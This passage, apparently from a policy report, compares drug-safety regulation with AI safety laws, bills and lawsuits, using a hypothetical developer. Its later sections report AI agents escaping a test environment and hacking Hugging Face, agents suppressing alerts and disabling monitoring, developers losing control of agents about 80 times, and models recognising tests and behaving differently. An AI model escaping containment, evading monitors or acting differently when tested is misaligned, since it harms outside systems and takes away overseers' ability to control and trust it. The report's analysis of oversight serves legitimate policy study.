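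The judges found that Servier "chose to avoid instigating any internal studies" of the link, whereas the tobacco companies were found to have stopped or hidden research. The quotation comes from extracts of the judgment chosen by Prescrire, an independent French journal on medicines, and Servier disputes the judgment. At the first trial, Servier's representative, Emmanuel Canet, admitted "an error of analysis" and a poor assessment of the risk, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator mauvaise appréciation du risque*. Jean-Philippe Seta, Servier's former chief executive, told the appeal court that nobody had set out to deceive.

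Only one of the four offences required proof that someone had died or been injured. The table draws on the Paris appeal court's statement (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2023).

| Offence | What it depended on | First trial, 2021 | Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated deception | Misleading people about a product in a way that endangered health | Guilty | Guilty |
| Involuntary manslaughter and injury | Deaths or injuries that the drug caused | Guilty | Guilty |
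| Fraudulently obtaining approval | Deceiving the regulator | Too late to prosecute | Guilty |
| Fraud | Tricking health insurers into paying | Not guilty | Companies guilty, Seta not guilty |

Servier's failure to run a safety study served as evidence that it had put sales before safety, but was not itself an offence on this list. Prosecutors also argued that Servier had caused the deaths and injuries by deliberately breaching a specific safety duty, which would have made that offence more serious, but both courts rejected the argument.

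The appeal court fined six Servier companies a total of €9.2 million and ordered them to pay health insurers €415.6 million in compensation for financial losses, about 45 times the total fines. It sentenced Seta to four years, with three suspended and one to be served at home under electronic monitoring. The first court had also fined the French medicines agency €303,000. Servier and Seta appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which does not appear to have ruled on the appeal.

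In an earlier civil case, the same court held that a seriously documented suspicion of danger was enough to require Servier to warn patients and doctors, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator la justice valide définitivement la responsabilité civile de Servier* reports.

Compensation for patients still depends on causation. Servier (2026) reports that by 30 June 2026 it had offered €291.4 million to 4,542 patients and paid €261.2 million of it. An official expert panel had examined 9,800 claims and attributed the illness to Mediator in 3,997 of them, or 41%.

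The decisive research came from outside the company. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, found that patients with unexplained heart valve disease were far more likely than other patients to have taken Mediator. Other researchers then used records on more than a million people with diabetes and found that those who took the drug were admitted to hospital with valve disease more often. Servier could have commissioned similar research years earlier.

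### How often companies do the required studies

The newest American figures, published in April 2026, show that companies had 1,636 required studies open on 30 September 2024 and that 30% were behind their original schedule. The percentages in the table are calculated from the FDA counts.

| Reason for the study | Open | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Serious safety risk | 885 | 25% |
| Use in children | 620 | 41% |
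| Confirming an accelerated approval | 113 | 17% |
| Drug approved on animal data | 18 | 0% |

Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, emphasizes, as the FDA does, the 70% that were on time. But more than a third of open studies had not begun, and the FDA counts these as on schedule until their planned start dates pass. The 316 studies that the FDA required in the 2018 fiscal year are more revealing. About six years later, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and were late with 24%. The FDA had released companies from another 20%, for example because the study was no longer feasible.

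Companies did better with studies that they had merely promised to do, fulfilling 69% of the promises they made in 2018. The required studies may be harder, so this does not show that voluntary promises work better than legal duties. Trials in children, for instance, often have to wait for safety results in adults. A study may also be late for a good reason, such as too few patients volunteering. Missing paperwork is harder to excuse. Companies owed the FDA 750 annual progress reports in the 2024 financial year, and the FDA never received 13% of them.

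Reports of side effects are even less complete. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions reported with those that occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. For specific serious reactions, the median was still about 85%.

A small share can be enough if the harm is unusual. In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. Heart attacks are much harder to catch this way. An older person with arthritis may well have one without taking Vioxx, so the doctor sees nothing odd to report. Finding a rise in such a common harm usually takes a controlled study.

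### The cost of waiting

The main objection to requiring proof first is that patients may die while a useful drug waits for approval. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. He argued that the law had harmed patients more than it helped them. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public can see the victims of a bad drug but rarely learns who would have lived if a good one had arrived sooner.

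Defenders reply that many of the missing drugs may have been useless. When American officials reviewed about 3,400 medicines that had reached the market before 1962, they judged roughly three in ten ineffective. The FDA had also kept thalidomide off the American market because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

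How long to wait before approving a drug depends partly on how quickly doctors would notice harm afterward. Suppose a drug has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20% chance of killing 1,000 people a year, and a one-year trial would show which. Waiting for the trial loses 0.8 × 1,000, or 800 lives on average. If doctors would otherwise need five years to notice that the drug was deadly, the trial saves 0.2 × 5,000, or 1,000 lives on average, so it is worth running. If they would notice in two years, the trial saves only 400, and it is better to release the drug at once.

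A regulator can therefore justify approving drugs earlier if it finds harm quickly afterwards. This is the best argument for accelerated approval, and late follow-up studies seriously weaken it because they delay the discovery of harm.

### What drug safety has that AI lacks

A drug regulator's strongest power is control over the company's right to sell. It can refuse approval until it sees the evidence, and it can withdraw approval later. Halden did not have to persuade any regulator that its chatbot was safe before releasing it. Some proposals for licensing AI would change that.

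Companies and regulators also report side effects in a common electronic format and use a shared medical dictionary. If one doctor writes "heart attack" and another writes "myocardial infarction", the database counts them together. Duties to report AI incidents are only starting to appear, and two developers might describe the same dangerous answer as a "hallucination" and a "policy failure", which would make the cases hard to count.

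Doctors would be harder to replace in a similar system for AI. They see the patient, usually know which medicines the patient takes, and can report suspected harm without the manufacturer's permission. Prescriptions also leave records outside the company, which made the large study of Mediator possible. Insurers have no such records for chatbots, so they could not compare hospital admissions between people who used Halden's model and people who did not.

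Halden has better internal records than any drug company. It can search its stored conversations for dangerous advice in an afternoon, while a drug company has to wait for someone to report a problem. Halden can also withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes. But outsiders cannot search those conversations or easily tell whether Halden has searched them, and privacy law may limit what Halden can share with them.

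Approval would also be harder to design for a chatbot than for a drug. A migraine pill has the same ingredients from year to year and is tested against migraine, while Halden may update its chatbot every few weeks, and users ask it about medicines, tax and divorce. A regulator that required proof before release would have to decide which uses Halden must test, and how much the model could change before earlier results were no longer valid.

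## What do AI laws and bills require developers to look for?

Most laws and bills on advanced AI require developers to look for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Few would clearly require Halden to run its two-week test for dangerous medicine advice. The laws and bills differ on who decides whether a developer has looked hard enough, and several leave much of that decision to the developer.

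The strictest duties apply only to the largest models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. We assume that Halden passes every threshold.

### Europe's two sets of duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing but does not list the hazards to test for. The list is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in August 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must study four risks for every model with systemic risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; serious cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale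 manipulation of people. They must also search for other systemic risks, including those to public health.

The Code also requires testers to try to draw out everything a model can do, since a criminal might do the same. The developer must usually bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or it cannot find anyone qualified. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, hold the model back, or withdraw it. It sends the Commission a report on each model explaining these judgments.

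The weak point is that the developer sets the level of risk it will accept. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that this leaves "the party whose conduct is in question to decide which risks are tolerable". The criticism is weaker in Europe, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

It is less clear whether Article 55 covers a model that Halden never releases. The Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that. But Article 55 includes risks from developing a model, and the Act's preamble indicates that these duties should always apply to models with systemic risk, even when a company uses them only internally.

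A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which need not be large. They include software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first. Suppose Halden sold hospitals a version of its chatbot for triage. Article 9 would require Halden to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Halden would also have to test the system before sale against measures it had chosen in advance, and keep its risk analysis up to date.

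Losing track of a patient's medicines is a foreseeable danger in a hospital, so Article 9 is the AI rule most likely to make Halden find the fault. But it would apply only to the hospital version, because the ordinary chatbot, which advised Tomas, would probably not count as high-risk.

Once the system was on sale, Article 72 would require Halden to collect and analyse data on how it performs, much as a drug company does with side effects. Hospitals would have to tell Halden about serious incidents, which would give it some of the kinds of reports that drug companies get from doctors. Article 73 would give Halden up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, or 10 if someone had died. Halden would also have to investigate the incident, and to tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that might hide the cause.

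For most of these uses, the supplier certifies its own system, and an official may never check its work unless something goes wrong. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring and emergency care from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

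### Following your own plan

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework", which must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of the assessments it made under the framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules like these, which require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

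The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Halden's chatbot could put thousands of people in hospital, one at a time, by giving bad medicine advice, and the harm would fall outside this definition.

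A duty to follow a plan is much weaker than a duty to test to a set standard. Suppose Halden promises to run 20 tests on each new model but runs only 18, while a rival promises five and runs all five. Halden has broken the law and the rival has complied, even though the rival knows far less about its model. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both companies to promise fewer tests.

Publication limits this to some extent. Customers, journalists and rivals can read a thin plan and criticise it, and a developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also requires the plan to cover certain subjects, such as cybersecurity, so a developer cannot leave them out altogether. But no official has to approve the plan, and the legislature removed a requirement for independent safety audits before passing the bill, as Cease, Weaver and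 colleagues (2025) note in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

An early dispute shows how much depends on the plan's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI's plan required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

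SB 53 covers models that a company uses internally. The developer's plan must address the risk that such a model will get around human oversight, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can buy it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to be confined to a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

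California's duty to report critical safety incidents might not cover a similar break-in, where an AI agent hacks another company without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer. Such an incident generally requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

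The penalties are also small. Cease and colleagues give the maximum as $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, Halden's test cost $1 million, so even if the state were certain to catch Halden skipping a promised test, the largest fine for that violation would only equal what Halden had saved. Halden would run the test and repair what it found only if the expected fine were above $1.5 million.

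New York's law is similar to California's but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. As in California, a developer that never tests may have nothing to report. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state office can make rules under the law and might ask for more detail over time. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

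### Stronger duties that lawmakers dropped

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with one focused on transparency and reporting. It still contains a statement of intent that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but it no longer contains the ban.

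California made a similar change. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether such a model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, before releasing it or using it beyond training and testing. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks, hire an independent auditor each year and be able to shut the model down.

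SB 1047 combined a duty to investigate with a duty of care like the one in negligence law. Its main penalty was much closer to a duty of outcome, because it applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state would not have needed to show harm to ask a court to order a company to stop breaking the rules. But a developer that skipped the assessment might have avoided a large fine if no such harm or threat resulted.

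Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, even when people used them only for low-risk tasks, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He then set up a working group whose report became the basis for SB 53, according to Cease and colleagues. SB 53 kept the idea of a written plan but dropped the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a dangerous model.

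A 2024 Colorado act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies using AI for these decisions would have had to assess its effects every year. A developer whose own testing showed that a system had caused discrimination would have had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. Lawmakers delayed the act's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

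The new law entitles people to notice when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they are also entitled to an explanation and a chance to ask for human review. Developers must give their customers information about a system, including its known limitations, but the law no longer requires reasonable care or yearly assessments. A developer that has never checked its software for bias knows of fewer limitations, so it has less to tell its customers. American chemicals law had the same problem before 2016.

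Some narrower duties for ordinary harms remain. California, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for preventing self-harm. A company could comply without studying how months of conversation with its chatbot affect users.

### Three bills in Congress

The federal government has no general law requiring AI developers to test their models, but members of Congress put forward three serious proposals in the second half of 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

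The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that version as in committee. The bill would have the government license private "independent verification organizations" to examine the largest developers. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that a verifier would assess whether a developer's plan, if followed properly, would be adequate to reduce catastrophic risk.

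That would address the main weakness of SB 53. A developer that promised only five tests would have to persuade a licensed outsider that five were enough. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Halden left out a required test for 60 days, it could owe up to $60 million. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be as much as $6 million. That is four times the amount needed to make Halden test for and repair the medicine fault, if the law covered that fault.

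Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version let developers decide whether to release a high-risk model by weighing the benefits and drawbacks themselves. The government could halt deployment, but only after a company with a strong reason to release the model had made the first decision. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and it still contains no binding federal safety standards.

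Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. This requirement makes it the closest of the three to drug law, where a company needs permission to sell. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verifiers for testing.

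Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve or require people to stay involved in AI research, so it could effectively ban fully automated AI development. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the draft, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

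The draft includes both kinds of duty. Developers would have to submit to testing whether or not anyone had been hurt, and they would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's computer, the victim could rely on the second duty. Tomas might not be able to, because he was using the chatbot himself and so may not count as a third party.

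In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is an outline rather than a bill, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators with employee-like access inside companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic had earlier proposed testing for four hazards: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz, 2026).

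Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This would keep negligence liability alongside testing requirements, whereas the EU's Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability.

### The texts compared

The table compares the laws and proposals on five questions. The FRONTIER Act entry takes the general approach from the revised bill and the reporting duties and penalties from the July version.

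| Law or proposal | Hazards to look for | Internal use covered? | Who judges the search | If the developer finds a hazard | Does enforcement need proof of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and Code | Four named systemic risks, plus others the developer identifies | Partly; unclear if never released | Developer, then the Commission | Reduce the risk, or hold back or withdraw the model | No |
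| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights | Yes, if the company puts the system to a high-risk use | Usually the developer, then national authorities | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level | No |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, as the developer's plan provides | Yes | Developer; the state can enforce the plan | Follow the plan | No |
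| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Yes | Much the same as SB 53 | Follow the plan | No |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | None; disclose known limitations | Only in important decisions about people | No one | Tell customers | No |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harms | Yes | Developer and a yearly auditor | Do not release if the risk is unreasonable | For the main fine, harm or an imminent threat |
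| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risks | Yes | Licensed private verifiers | Report it; the government can block the model | No |
| MONITOR Act | Dangers of advanced models | Approval concerns release | Private verifiers, then the government | The government can refuse approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Dangers covered by government standards | Yes | Government evaluators | The government can block the model | Only for liability to third parties |
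| Amodei's outline | Risks of frontier models and of automated AI research | Yes | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government can block risky training | No, except in lawsuits |

The texts differ mainly in who judges a developer's search for hazards and what happens if it finds one. They differ less in whether they regulate investigation or outcome, because almost all of them allow penalties or orders without proof of harm. Under SB 53, Halden could lawfully release the model after finding a serious hazard if it did what its plan said about such hazards, whereas under the SAFE AI draft an official could stop the release.

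The hazards these laws and bills cover are also oddly similar. A developer that meets the frontier rules will know a good deal about whether its model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, but may know little about whether it gives older patients bad advice. Legislators may have sensible reasons for this focus. A catastrophe could bankrupt the developer before it had compensated everyone, so lawsuits are a poor deterrent, while doctors and courts already deal with individual injuries. But that reasoning holds only if victims of ordinary harm can trace it to the chatbot, and people like Tomas often cannot.

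### Cost and the science of testing

Opponents of compulsory testing say it costs too much, especially for small companies. Amodei points to revenue thresholds, such as California's $500 million, as a way to spare them, but start-ups dispute that this works, according to Lawfare. A small company that builds its product on Halden's model may have to answer customers' questions about Halden's compliance even if no law applies to the small company directly.

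The direct cost to developers seems manageable. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million could spend $5 million a year on testing, or 1% of its revenue. Developers could lose more money if each new model had to wait months for approval, or if outside testers leaked trade secrets. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets from published reports, though verifiers would presumably still need to see some of them.

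A stronger objection is that nobody yet knows how to test models well. Amodei has argued that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how best to test for the most serious risks. A law written then could have led to pointless compliance work. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A clean result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves with real users.

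Supporters of the FRONTIER Act draw the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. The organisation Fathom helped develop the idea of private verifiers. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a member of Fathom, complains that the public depends almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* that competing verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But if verifiers competed for developers' business, the least demanding one might win the most customers, and the government would have to watch for this when it renewed their licences.

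The poor quality of current tests is a good reason not to write a permanent list of them into a statute, but a weaker reason to require no tests at all, because developers have less incentive to improve tests they don't have to run. Article 55 requires methods that reflect the state of the art, so the standard rises as the science improves. However, Halden and the Commission could disagree about what the state of the art is, and the Commission would need experts skilled enough to win that dispute.

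### Who writes the rules, and who checks the boxes

Critics also worry that the leading companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Strict rules could protect a leader from newer rivals that cannot afford to comply.

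Companies can also use their influence to get weaker rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Amodei's outline the following month was more demanding. It proposed that evaluators work inside a company with the access of an employee, which a company that wanted only to protect itself would have little reason to suggest. Neither document settles how much influence Anthropic should have over the rules.

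Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. The SAFE AI draft gives the government that power. But the government also needs companies' help to understand their models, and evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems the way its staff do. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce that risk, but they would lose some of their expertise.

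Developers can treat even well-written duties as paperwork. Singhal warns that a developer could satisfy its framework "to the letter" while the wider system remained unsafe, because harm also depends on the people and tools around a model. New York City's hiring law is a discouraging precedent because employers could leave small groups out of a bias audit and still comply. The Code of Practice is better designed to avoid this because it requires developers to look for risks beyond the four it lists, but someone has to read their reports critically.

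The regulator therefore needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an OpenAI proposal for compulsory evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. It concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It suggested that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the July bill's new office would be "unprepared" and "underpowered" because it would have to hire people and write rules within 180 days.

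For a regulator with few staff, a power to refuse approval is more useful than a power to punish, because the developer has to produce the evidence and loses money while it waits to sell its model. To punish a developer after release, the regulator has to prove the violation itself. But an understaffed approval office may hold up useful models for months, or approve them without looking closely and give the public reassurance that the tests did not justify.

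### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined a developer for failing to test a frontier model. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New York's and Colorado's laws do not apply yet. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but no court seems to have imposed a penalty under it. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, and California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in.

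It is too soon to conclude that the laws do not work. Regulators usually begin by asking questions, and the threat of a fine may lead companies to test even if no one is fined. But California's maximum penalty is so small that a developer worried mainly about money would have little reason to fear it.

For now, federal action is coming from the White House, not Congress. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the SAFE AI draft became law in January 2027, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately order that a dangerous model be stopped, but most of the draft's other measures would not begin until July 2028.

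## What must be proved in lawsuits over AI harm, and how is a developer's own testing used?

While Congress considers new AI laws, several states are suing developers under older ones. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which hundreds of the company's AI agents carried out after escaping from a test environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance. Neither law was written with AI in mind, and the complaint's first page does not list SB 53 among the statutes. The state has not yet proved any of its allegations.

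### What California has to prove

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising. A private person can sue under it only after losing money or property, but the Attorney General can sue without showing that anyone did. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that anybody relied on them.

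Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. He alleges that it actually removed safeguards during testing and broke its own internal policies. The break-in is evidence that the assurances were false, but the state could in principle have brought this claim even if no agent had escaped.

Harm matters more to the remedies. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, which will require evidence of their losses. The state also wants civil penalties, which do not depend on loss.

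A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as health or safety. Typical examples are a blocked road or a factory's fumes. The state does not have to identify an injured person, and a court can act before any harm occurs if the harm is likely enough. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet. OpenAI could answer that a general risk of hacking is too vague to count as a public nuisance, or that it has since fixed the problem.

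Nuisance law may also protect a company that never investigated the danger. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a California appeal court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in people's homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while actually knowing the danger. Proof that they should have known would not have been enough. OpenAI's position is different because its own agents did the damage, whereas the paint companies had sold a product to other people. But if the court requires actual knowledge in OpenAI's case too, what OpenAI knew could decide the claim.

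### What OpenAI allegedly knew

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The phrase "ignored or missed" leaves the state room to prove either knowledge or carelessness.

OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Learning of it late might help to show that OpenAI did not knowingly let the attack continue, but it is a poor defence against a claim that the company should have been watching. Lawyers for the California Attorney General treat it as evidence of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring.

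The most striking allegation concerns incidents that OpenAI did notice. The company told California Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state had served a subpoena in late September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI answered with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

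Bonta also uses OpenAI's published findings against it. The lawsuit cites the company's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A developer that had never studied these risks would not have given the state this evidence.

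OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

The repairs are a reasonable argument against a sweeping court order, but not against the claim that earlier statements were misleading. If every careful developer has had the same trouble, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but the danger was also easy to foresee. Courts do not always accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In the T.J. Hooper case (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although most other tugs had none.

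### What $2,500 buys

The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, or $400,000 if both OpenAI companies named in the suit had to pay. But if a million people received misleading statements and the judge counted each person as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

Californian judges have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation but counted about 240,000 violations, because each misleading brochure or set of instructions could be counted separately.

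The largest penalties may therefore depend much more on how often OpenAI described its testing as safe than on how often the testing went wrong. Another company might respond by deleting reassuring statements from its website, which is cheaper than improving its tests. SB 53 limits this tactic by requiring large developers to publish a safety plan. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state calls unlawful, which could cost far more than a fine per incident.

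### When a private group sues over the same attack

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI over the same attack in September. It also used the Unfair Competition Law, but as a private plaintiff it had to show an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit cites dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

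The nonprofit says OpenAI broke a computer crime law against "knowingly" accessing other people's systems without permission. To prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents, the nonprofit cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The California law does not establish what OpenAI's staff knew, and a developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

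Much of the nonprofit's account comes from OpenAI's technical report and the independent report. OpenAI now cites those reports as proof of its good faith.

### How hard should a rival look?

Suppose Halden also tests AI agents, and they have already entered several outside systems. Nobody at Halden has searched the logs. There is a 20% chance that an outsider will notice, and Halden would then lose $50 million in penalties, legal fees and business, so doing nothing costs it $10 million on average. Searching the logs costs $1 million, and telling the victims and the state leads to another $20 million in costs, for a total of $21 million.

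Looking would save Halden money only if closing the gap in its defences saved it more than $11 million later. That is quite possible, since a second attack could be much worse than the first. If outsiders noticed such break-ins more than 42% of the time, Halden would be better off looking even without that saving.

California's case gives rival developers reasons both for and against counting their own incidents. The 80 incidents now appear in almost every account of the lawsuit, and a company that keeps no count has no embarrassing number to hand over. But OpenAI's failure to notice the attack did not prevent the lawsuit, because Hugging Face noticed it. A rival has much more reason to hope it can stay ignorant of a fault that hurts people quietly, like Halden's medicine fault, than to hope another technology company will overlook hundreds of intruders.

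The allegation about withheld details also matters because the court's ruling could affect how rivals keep records. If the court punishes OpenAI mainly for having had 80 incidents, rivals will learn to record fewer incidents, whereas punishing it for misleading people and refusing to explain will give them more reason to keep good records and share them.

### Florida and the pleading of a missing test

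Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. The suit's ten counts cover deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes unusually direct use of OpenAI's testing. In 2023, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that warned of the model's limits, including that it might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida cites that warning to show that the company had known of the danger for years.

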